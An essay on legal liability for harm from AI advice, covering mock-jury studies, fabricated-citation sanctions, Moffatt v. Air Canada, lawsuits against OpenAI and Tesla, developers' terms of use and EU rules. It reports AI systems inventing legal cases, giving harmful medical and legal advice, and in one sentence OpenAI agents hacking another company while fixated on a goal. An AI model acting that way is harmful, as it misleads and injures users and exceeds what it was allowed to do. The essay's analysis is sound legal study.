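### Is the doctor a moral crumple zone?

The harshest judgements in these studies don't fit the definition of a moral crumple zone very well. Mock jurors heavily blamed the radiologist who dismissed a correct alert, but the AI had worked, so there was no system failure for the radiologist to take the blame for. Some of that blame may be fair, as it would be for a rheumatologist who ignored a correct warning about methotrexate.

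A high rate of false alarms makes the case less clear. Radiologists who see many false alerts learn to discount them, and jurors who don't know this may think the radiologist ignored a nearly perfect machine. The radiologist then takes the blame for a reaction the product encouraged. A developer may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous bleed, so the high rate isn't necessarily a design flaw. But the false alarms help explain why people were much more lenient when they knew the error rate.

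The evidence is mixed on whether people blame a doctor less for a mistake when the AI was wrong too. Participants in the dosage studies were relatively lenient towards doctors who followed wrong advice. In the radiology study, when the AI had also missed the abnormality and participants knew nothing about its error rate, 50% to 64% of them sided against the radiologist, about as many as when there was no AI.

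Neither result shows whether the doctor took blame that belonged to the developer, because none of these studies let participants blame a developer. Participants could only find for or against the doctor, or rate the doctor's decision. If jurors excuse a doctor for following a wrong recommendation and nobody sues the developer, the patient may get no compensation, and neither the doctor nor the developer will be held responsible for the error.

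Nguyen and colleagues put a company on trial alongside a user, but none of their cases involved a doctor. In one, a man asked a physically fit friend for a weight-loss plan. The friend passed on a diet from an AI and suggested adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man had a kidney condition, ignored the AI's warning to consult a doctor, and was hospitalized because of the fasting. The AI's diet was safe, and in one group 49 of 54 answers assigned no fault to the company that had built and deployed the system.

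Participants were more willing to blame the company when its system had contributed to the harm. In one case, an AI revealed parts of an author's unpublished novel, and 29 of 47 answers gave the company between a quarter and half of the fault. In another, an AI deleted a shop's files, and 25 of 46 answers did the same.

Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about a legal rule under which a company with even 1% of the fault might have to pay the user's share too. This made no detectable difference to whether they found the company at fault. The result is some evidence against a possible objection to including the developer, that jurors might blame it just because it can afford to pay.

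The most useful next mock-jury study would have a doctor follow wrong advice that harms a patient, with both the doctor and the AI's developer as defendants. It could also vary how easy the error was to spot and how careful the developer had been, which the general blame experiments didn't do. In another version, the same advice could come from a printed handbook instead of an AI. If doctors are moral crumple zones, jurors should put most of the fault on the doctor even when the doctor had no realistic way to spot the error, and they should put less on the AI's developer than on an equally careless publisher. Such a study would still leave out the possibility that a court removes the developer from the case before the jury decides. A court may do this, for instance, under the learned intermediary doctrine, which can let a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor.

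## Court cases over AI advice that someone relied on

Researchers choose the defendants that mock jurors judge, but in a real dispute someone has to decide whom to sue or punish. A developer that nobody names does not have to defend its product. Most decided cases about bad AI advice involve people who filed citations invented by AI in court, where a judge or an opposing lawyer was likely to look them up.

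### Lawyers and invented citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions to show otherwise, but his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he later said he had thought was a kind of search engine. It produced summaries of several decisions that didn't exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief in March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited.

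In *Mata v. Avianca* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases that Mata's lawyers had cited. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and they didn't admit this until late May. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions.

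Schwartz said in his defence that he had never imagined ChatGPT could make cases up. Castel wrote that there was nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation, and he had searched for one of the cases and failed to find it.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at about 712. By October 10, 2026, the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. U.S. entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first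 nine months of 2026.

These figures don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment, and Charlotin includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

Most fines are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest, $110,204, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon, in which three briefs cited 15 cases that didn't exist. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) breaks down the total. Judge Mark Clarke fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $500 for each false case and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations, or $15,500 in all. He also ordered Brigandi and a local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, to pay $94,704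 of the other side's legal fees, partly because he feared that lawyers might decide a fixed fine per fake case was worth paying. The clients also lost their claims.

Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier", the ABA Journal reported. The next largest American figure in the database is $85,568, from Florida. More recently, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The highest Canadian figure by June 2026 was C$31,150, which a lawyer had to pay the professional regulator in costs (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

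Brigandi says he never used AI, and this may be true. Clarke thought the client had probably used it to draft the briefs. But a lawyer who files a brief vouches for its contents, even if someone else or an AI wrote it.

### Why these penalties don't reach developers

None of these orders made a developer pay anything, and neither did those in cases where the false citations came from products sold to lawyers for legal research. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reported that a Pennsylvania judge fined a lawyer $4,000 in January 2026 over eight fake citations from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". Such errors are common enough for a developer to expect them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research systems of this type produced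 false material 17% to 33% of the time.

Courts have treated the risk of relying on AI as a reason for lawyers to check more carefully. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Judges who punish only the lawyers haven't necessarily considered the developers' conduct and cleared them. Judge Castel punished Mata's lawyers mainly under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which covers lawyers, law firms and parties. OpenAI was none of these, so he couldn't have fined it under that rule however careless it had been. A lawyer who wanted the developer to share the cost would have to sue it separately and explain why nobody had checked the cited cases.

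### Is the lawyer a moral crumple zone?

Schwartz doesn't fit the definition of a moral crumple zone well. He had about thirty years of experience, a month's extension to prepare the brief, and an easy way to check ChatGPT's citations. A third of a joint $5,000 fine isn't obviously more than he deserved. The ruling also didn't make ChatGPT look faultless, since Judge Castel spent several pages on the flaws in its fake decisions and called the reasoning in one "gibberish".

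Courts in these cases also punished lawyers partly for what they did after someone caught the error. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if Mata's lawyers had owned up promptly. In February 2026, another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. The fines are therefore higher than courts would impose just for trusting an AI.

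Blame is harder to assign to lawyers who sign or sponsor other people's work. LoDuca had relied on a colleague he had known for more than 25 years, not on ChatGPT. Murphy, the local lawyer in Oregon, didn't sign the briefs and said that he learned of the fake cases from the other side. Clarke still ordered Murphy to pay $14,206, because local rules required him to take a meaningful part in the case and he had chosen not to supervise Brigandi's work.

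A Delaware judge was more lenient in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers at fault for a brief but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. The judge may have spared the lawyer because of their limited control, their apology, or both.

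Some AI errors are also easier to catch than others. A lawyer can find out in about a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that an AI has misdescribed it. Charlotin's database records both kinds of error. The term "moral crumple zone" would fit a lawyer who checked that a case existed, read it quickly and missed a subtle misstatement better than it fits Schwartz, especially if the research product's vendor had promised accurate summaries.

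People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries, more than lawyers do. They may not know where to look up a case or how to read one, and judges seem to make some allowance for this. Among the newest entries in a May 2026 copy of the database, covering about two weeks, 9 of the 18 for American lawyers recorded a sum of money, compared with none of the 27 for Americans representing themselves, most of which recorded a warning. But the consequences can go beyond a warning. An Iowa appeals court refused to consider the issues one person had raised because no valid authority supported them.

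### The airline that disowned its chatbot

Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. According to its answer, customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. The airline refused because it doesn't accept applications after the trip.

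Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

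The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on a page that the chatbot's answer linked to. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

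Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer about as easily as Schwartz could have looked up a case. The decisions differed because people need a reason to check as well as the means. Professional rules gave Schwartz a reason to check from the start, and his failed search gave him another. Moffatt was asking an airline about its own refund policy and had no reason to suspect the answer was wrong. Moffatt had also phoned an employee to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee had corrected the mistake.

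Air Canada, the deployer, tried to put the cost of the error on its customer but had to pay it itself, so the customer didn't become a moral crumple zone. The decision doesn't name a developer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. If another company had built it, Air Canada might have been able to recover the money under their contract, but few companies would sue a supplier over C$812.

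The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent because small-claims rulings don't bind other courts. An employee represented the airline and may not have presented its best case. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but lost that argument because it never gave the tribunal a copy. Another company with a clear contract and a good lawyer might do better.

### Suits against developers

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026, over advice that it says ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre, who is neither plaintiff nor defendant. She had settled a disability insurance claim with Nippon in January 2024. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts Nippon's allegations about what happened next. About a year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that she had signed away the right to do so. She uploaded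 their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT answered that he had. She fired him and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

The court refused, and Dela Torre used ChatGPT again to bring a new lawsuit. Nippon counts 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case alone, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*).

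In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its position is that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. In passages Kalish quotes, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool" that improves access to justice. It also argues that a system which predicts text can't have the knowledge and intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon replies that it is suing the company, not the chatbot, and that a company is responsible for its tools. It has also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon says contradicts the portrayal of ChatGPT as a mere text predictor.

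OpenAI praises ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice, which Kalish thinks is inconsistent. The two claims are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, because a tool can be useful without intending anything. The weakness in OpenAI's argument is that a machine's lack of intent doesn't settle what the company intended or should have foreseen. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product design, because the trouble came from what OpenAI had built ChatGPT to do rather than from an invented fact.

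Dela Torre is hard to classify. She had more reason for doubt than Moffatt did, because a lawyer had already given her the right answer before she asked ChatGPT. But the advice she followed was partly about whom to trust, and it turned her against the lawyer, the one person who could have corrected it.

The case was still pending in October 2026. If OpenAI wins because it lacked the necessary intent, the ruling will not settle whether a developer can be liable for carelessness. If Nippon wins, OpenAI will owe money to the company the user harmed, but the user will still have lost her case and will still be without her lawyer.

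In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT, which he had used for months, encouraged him instead of steering him firmly towards help, and that OpenAI had released a defective product. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. Citing its terms of use, it argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. It also argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

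The misuse argument goes further than the enabling framing, because OpenAI claims that the user not only acted on the system's output but also used the system in a way the company had forbidden. How much this should count depends on whether the company could foresee such use and what it did to prevent harm. Some people in distress, including teenagers, will predictably confide in a public chatbot, and a minor in a crisis is very far from the free and informed person in Hart and Honoré's argument. But repeated directions to seek help would be evidence that OpenAI had taken some care. The family and the company disagree about whether that care was adequate.

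A suit over health advice is closer to the example of the patient who asks a chatbot about methotrexate. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to put off seeking care until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If his account is right, he got the advice directly from the developer's product, with no doctor or hospital as an intermediary. A court that reached the merits would have to decide how much checking a developer can expect from someone with no medical training.

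### A jury that blamed both the driver and the maker

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault between a careless user of Autopilot and Tesla, which made the system. Autopilot steers and brakes rather than giving advice, and none of the decisions about AI advice has yet divided fault this way.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

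In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for the driver. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down what they ordered Tesla to pay:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
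| Total | about $243 million |

The first two sums together are Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in compensation. The jury considered McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but only Tesla has to pay punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of what it owes. A company can bear the smaller share of the fault and still have a strong financial reason to change its product.

Tesla argues that the driver's mistake caused the crash, not a defect in the car (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). It also objected to the jury hearing what its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said publicly about Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Public statements like Musk's matter for advisory systems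 too, because a developer that tells customers how accurate its system is may find it harder to argue later that they should have known better than to rely on it.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, lists the case as pending. In a brief filed on July 9, 2026, the Chamber urged the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the ruling would require manufacturers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief the same day asking the court to do the same or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to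 about $128 million.

A court that applied the jury's approach to advice could find that a junior doctor was careless not to check a dose and that the developer was careless to release a system that got the dose wrong. But the victims of the Key Largo crash were bystanders who had not chosen to trust Autopilot, and jurors may be less generous to someone who followed bad advice and harmed only themselves.

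### Who pays depends on who stands between

When professionals relied on AI, courts have usually held them responsible, sometimes along with a law firm or a colleague. When a customer relied on an airline's chatbot, the court held the airline responsible. The lawyers already owed a duty to the court, and the airline owed one to its customer, and those duties were enough to decide the cases. A consumer who asks a general chatbot for advice has no lawyer or company between them and the developer, which makes the developer the obvious target. That may be why the suits against OpenAI come from these users or from people their actions affected.

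If this pattern holds, developers face more legal pressure over answers they give directly to the public than over the same answers given to professionals. But the evidence about deployers comes from a single small claim, and the evidence about consumers comes from complaints and a company's replies rather than judgments.

The cases are also not a representative sample. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations as part of their work, so courts find many of the fake ones. Nobody routinely reviews the advice that a doctor or a patient got from a chatbot, and harm from it may never reach a court. Moffatt pursued a claim of C$880 for more than a year, which most customers wouldn't do. When a company quietly refunds a customer, there is no court decision to count.

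Settlements keep some of the most informative cases from reaching a jury. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial, according to Electrek, but has settled several other cases since. One concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge had let the family argue that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements misled customers. Tesla then settled on confidential terms before trial, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Public records may therefore understate how much companies pay for harm involving their systems, and don't show how a jury would have divided the fault in the cases companies were least willing to take to trial.

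## Laws, legal doctrines and terms of use that tell users to check

OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use when it answered the Raine family's lawsuit. Developers' terms usually make users responsible for checking what an AI produces, and some laws also require a person to check it or assume that someone will. These rules differ in who is expected to check, and in how much an injured person can recover from the developer if the check fails.

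### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require of users

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate an answer's accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on an answer without confirming it independently. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) give no warranty of accuracy and tell people not to rely on its services for professional advice.

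Anthropic and Google also have separate policies on human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers advice and decisions in areas such as medicine, law and credit. Google's policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that affect people's rights, according to the summary *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The table combines these policies with the three companies' terms for American consumers.

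| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | User must evaluate output before using or sharing it | User should confirm output independently before relying on it | No warranty of accuracy |
| Professional advice | Output is no substitute for it | User may not rely on output for advice about investments | User should not rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice |
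| Human review | "As appropriate", and no use of output for important decisions about a person | A qualified person must review high-risk advice | A person must supervise automated decisions that affect people's rights |
| Most the company will pay a user | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
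| Who must cover the company's costs if someone else sues it | Businesses | All users | Businesses, if they used the service unlawfully or broke the terms |

If the limits hold, a user who paid $20 a month for a year and then followed an answer that put them in hospital could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. Moffatt won more than either amount from Air Canada in a dispute over a plane fare. All three companies say their limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's don't cover gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

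Anthropic's policy on high-risk advice gives the most detail about who should do the checking. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it. A bank that followed this policy would have to let its loan officers overrule the model, which removes a common obstacle to refusing bad advice. But the policy doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs, and it makes the reviewer "responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. The policy also seems aimed at people who advise or decide about others. A patient who asks Claude about their own tablets gets only the general instruction to confirm the answer.

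OpenAI gives professional users similar instructions. Its *Business Terms* make customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output. Its *Service Terms* tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the information it gives and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it when making decisions about a patient. They also forbid using it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

That wording closely follows a US statute that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals. If OpenAI chose its wording with this exemption in mind, the instruction to check helps the product avoid regulatory review as well as limiting OpenAI's liability.

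Other developers' terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers the terms that six AI services offered to European consumers in November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. All six made users solely responsible for whether outputs met the provider's rules, and none explained how users could control this. Much of that responsibility concerns illegal or infringing content rather than accuracy, but none of the services promised accuracy.

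Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are probably unfair under EU consumer law. People rarely read terms of use, so a warning there helps the company's legal position more than it changes users' habits, though a company can reasonably reply that it doesn't know what each user will do with an answer and that a warning is better than none. Pandit and colleagues also report that one of Mistral's terms forbade customers to tell the authorities about a "serious incident" unless AI laws required them to, a restriction that could directly weaken the pressure on developers.

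### When the injured person never agreed to the terms

A patient harmed because a junior doctor followed a chatbot's advice hasn't agreed to the chatbot's terms. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so the $100 limit wouldn't apply to the patient's claim against the developer. Google's terms state that they create no legal rights for other people, but that only stops those people from enforcing the terms, not from suing for negligence.

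Accepting the terms of use may not block every claim. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used statement of American product liability law, a seller's disclaimer doesn't defeat an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone. This helps only if a court treats the AI as a product. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot could be a product for claims of defective design, despite disclaimers in its terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

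Terms can still make the user pay for a third party's claim through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a doctor used Claude through a consumer account, and the injured patient won $500,000 from Anthropic. Under the indemnity in its consumer terms, Anthropic could ask the doctor to repay that amount and its legal fees. The clause covers claims related to the doctor's use of the service, even if the doctor was not careless. OpenAI's similar clause applies only to businesses.

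Such an indemnity comes close to writing a moral crumple zone into a contract, although it might not work. Courts often refuse to make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so very clearly, and few individuals could pay the amount owed. A hospital is a more realistic target because it has money and insurance.

The developer can also use its terms as evidence that it warned the doctor to check, and argue that the doctor's failure to do so caused the harm. This doesn't prevent the patient from suing, but it may persuade a jury to assign more of the fault to the doctor.

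### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

American courts developed the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs. Under the doctrine, a drug maker can meet its duty to warn patients about a drug's risks by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can judge which risks matter. The doctor must then tell the patient about those risks. If the doctor doesn't, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice but can't win a failure-to-warn claim against the drug maker.

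Etkin and Joralemon explain that the doctrine works differently depending on who receives the AI's advice. They cite a study in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, and verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug. Taking the two together can cause dangerously low blood pressure.

If a hospital's software gives an answer to a doctor, the learned intermediary doctrine may protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient, because the doctor stands between them. If the patient asks a chatbot at home, no doctor is involved and the reason for the protection disappears. Courts have held that a manufacturer must warn the patient directly when there is no learned intermediary. Etkin and Joralemon say it is unsettled whether patients could then sue AI developers for negligence, under strict product liability or on some other basis.

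The doctrine covers only claims of failure to warn, so even when there is a doctor, a patient could still argue that the developer designed the system badly. The warning also has to be adequate. A drug's label lists particular side effects and interactions, while a notice that an AI "may be inaccurate" doesn't help a doctor decide which of its answers to check. A court could reasonably find such a notice inadequate if the developer knew that its system often missed drug interactions.

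*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article about misdiagnosis by generative AI, objects to applying the doctrine at all. It argues that the doctrine assumes a doctor is well placed to evaluate a product's risks, but that a developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect when an AI has invented convincing evidence for a recommendation. The doctrine also dates from a time when manufacturers couldn't easily warn patients themselves, whereas a developer can put a warning on the screen.

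The objection is strongest for errors that only the developer could find through testing. For other errors, the old assumption still holds. A doctor may have information that the system lacks, such as a patient's poor kidney function, and any prescriber can look up an interaction between two drugs. The doctrine would make more sense for AI if its protection depended on whether the doctor could realistically have caught the particular error.

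A rule that always leaves responsibility with the doctor can also fail the patient. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a "legal fiction" that AI systems are only ever advisory. If even experienced doctors couldn't have spotted an error, the patient will struggle to prove their doctor was negligent. The doctrine could also block a claim that the developer failed to warn, so the patient might recover nothing from either.

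### Doctors may have to ask about chatbots

When AI gives advice directly to patients, doctors may still have to check it. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of its advice. As such advice becomes common, courts may expect a careful doctor to ask patients about it. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that doctors ask briefly at the start of an appointment.

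Part of this duty already exists, because American doctors are expected to ask what medicines and supplements a patient takes. A patient who has stopped taking a drug on a chatbot's advice may not mention it, and asking about chatbot advice too would take little time. But a doctor who forgot to ask could take some of the blame for advice from a system they had never used, chosen or seen. That doctor would have even less control over the AI than the loan officer in the opening example.

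Etkin and Joralemon note that if AI tools improve enough, failing to consult one could also become malpractice for doctors. A doctor could then be at fault for not asking the AI, for following its bad advice, or for missing what another AI had told the patient.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides oversight of a high-risk system between its developer, called the provider, and its deployer. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the bank in the loan example and its supplier would both have duties.

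Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since even training may not remove the bias.

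Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Neither article imposes a duty on the individual loan officer. Regulators can fine companies that breach these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The supplier must also meet separate accuracy requirements, so it can't excuse an inaccurate model by saying the bank should have caught the errors. But the Act doesn't give people who are refused a loan a right to compensation from either company.

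Critics worry that a person whose job is to satisfy the law will get the blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that oversight laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can do the job. If a law requires something people can't reliably do, they will eventually fail, and their failure may look like negligence. Htin proposes presuming that the developer was negligent when an AI causes harm nobody can explain, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard.

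This criticism is too broad when applied to the AI Act, which does require training, authority and support, but it is more convincing about the details of those requirements. "Necessary support" might mean ten minutes per file or only two minutes, and an employer that allows two could still present the officer's signature as proof of oversight.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. It recommends several layers of oversight. A loan officer could check individual files, while the developer looked for patterns across thousands of decisions and a compliance officer enforced the rules. This would suit the biased loan model and make it harder to blame the loan officer for a failure in someone else's layer.

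A developer can avoid some of the duties in Article 14 by choosing its market. The Act classifies a system partly by its intended purpose, which depends on the developer's instructions and advertising. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could use it to assess loans. If a bank adapts one for that purpose, Article 25 can make the bank the provider, with a provider's duties. The original developer must normally give the bank information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Terms that forbid customers to use output for credit decisions could therefore legally protect a developer, even if it knows that some customers ignore them.

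The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them without changing their content. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties for uses such as credit and recruitment now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including many medical devices, start in August 2028.

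Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its delay only postponed the problem. Htin thinks such laws do too little to make oversight work. Both could be right if companies produce a lot of paperwork while the loan officer still has only two minutes per file.

### Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim money from the developer without proving carelessness. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

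Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't pay a patient less because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a defective dosage system recommends the wrong dose to a junior doctor who fails to check it, the developer is still liable to the patient for the full damage. The developer may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. This fits Zimmerman's point that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

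The rule changes when the injured person is the one who failed to check. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the person's own fault contributed to the harm. A patient who took methotrexate every day on a chatbot's advice, despite a pharmacy label marked "once a week", might lose some or all of their compensation. The Directive leaves national courts to decide how much checking to expect from a patient.

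Terms of use don't help the developer much here. The Directive bars companies from limiting this liability by contract, and according to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. To help claimants with evidence, courts must presume that the AI caused the harm if its complexity makes this too hard to prove and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. Htin describes a rule more generous to claimants, in which complexity alone is enough for the presumption.

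It is unclear whether wrong advice counts as a defect. The preamble states that information isn't a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. A column in the newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A patient could argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer shows a defect in the software itself. A developer would probably compare the answer to the newspaper column.

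The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. So it wouldn't help Moffatt, the applicants whom the biased loan model turned away, or a lawyer fined for fake citations.

Those people would need to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have let courts presume a link between a company's failure to take care and the output of its AI. But its preamble excluded harm from a human decision when the AI "only provided information or advice", because people could trace that harm to the human's act. This reasoning is an example of the enabling framing. People harmed by AI advice therefore lost less from the withdrawal than it may seem, because the proposal wasn't designed for their cases.

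### California's limit on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The law would probably stop a company in California from arguing that its chatbot is responsible for its own actions, as the tribunal thought Air Canada was doing.

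AB 316 does much less about the enabling framing. The developer of an advisory system doesn't usually need to argue that its AI acted alone, because its best argument is that a human made the decision. The law expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It also applies to users, so a doctor can't use the AI's autonomy as a defence either.

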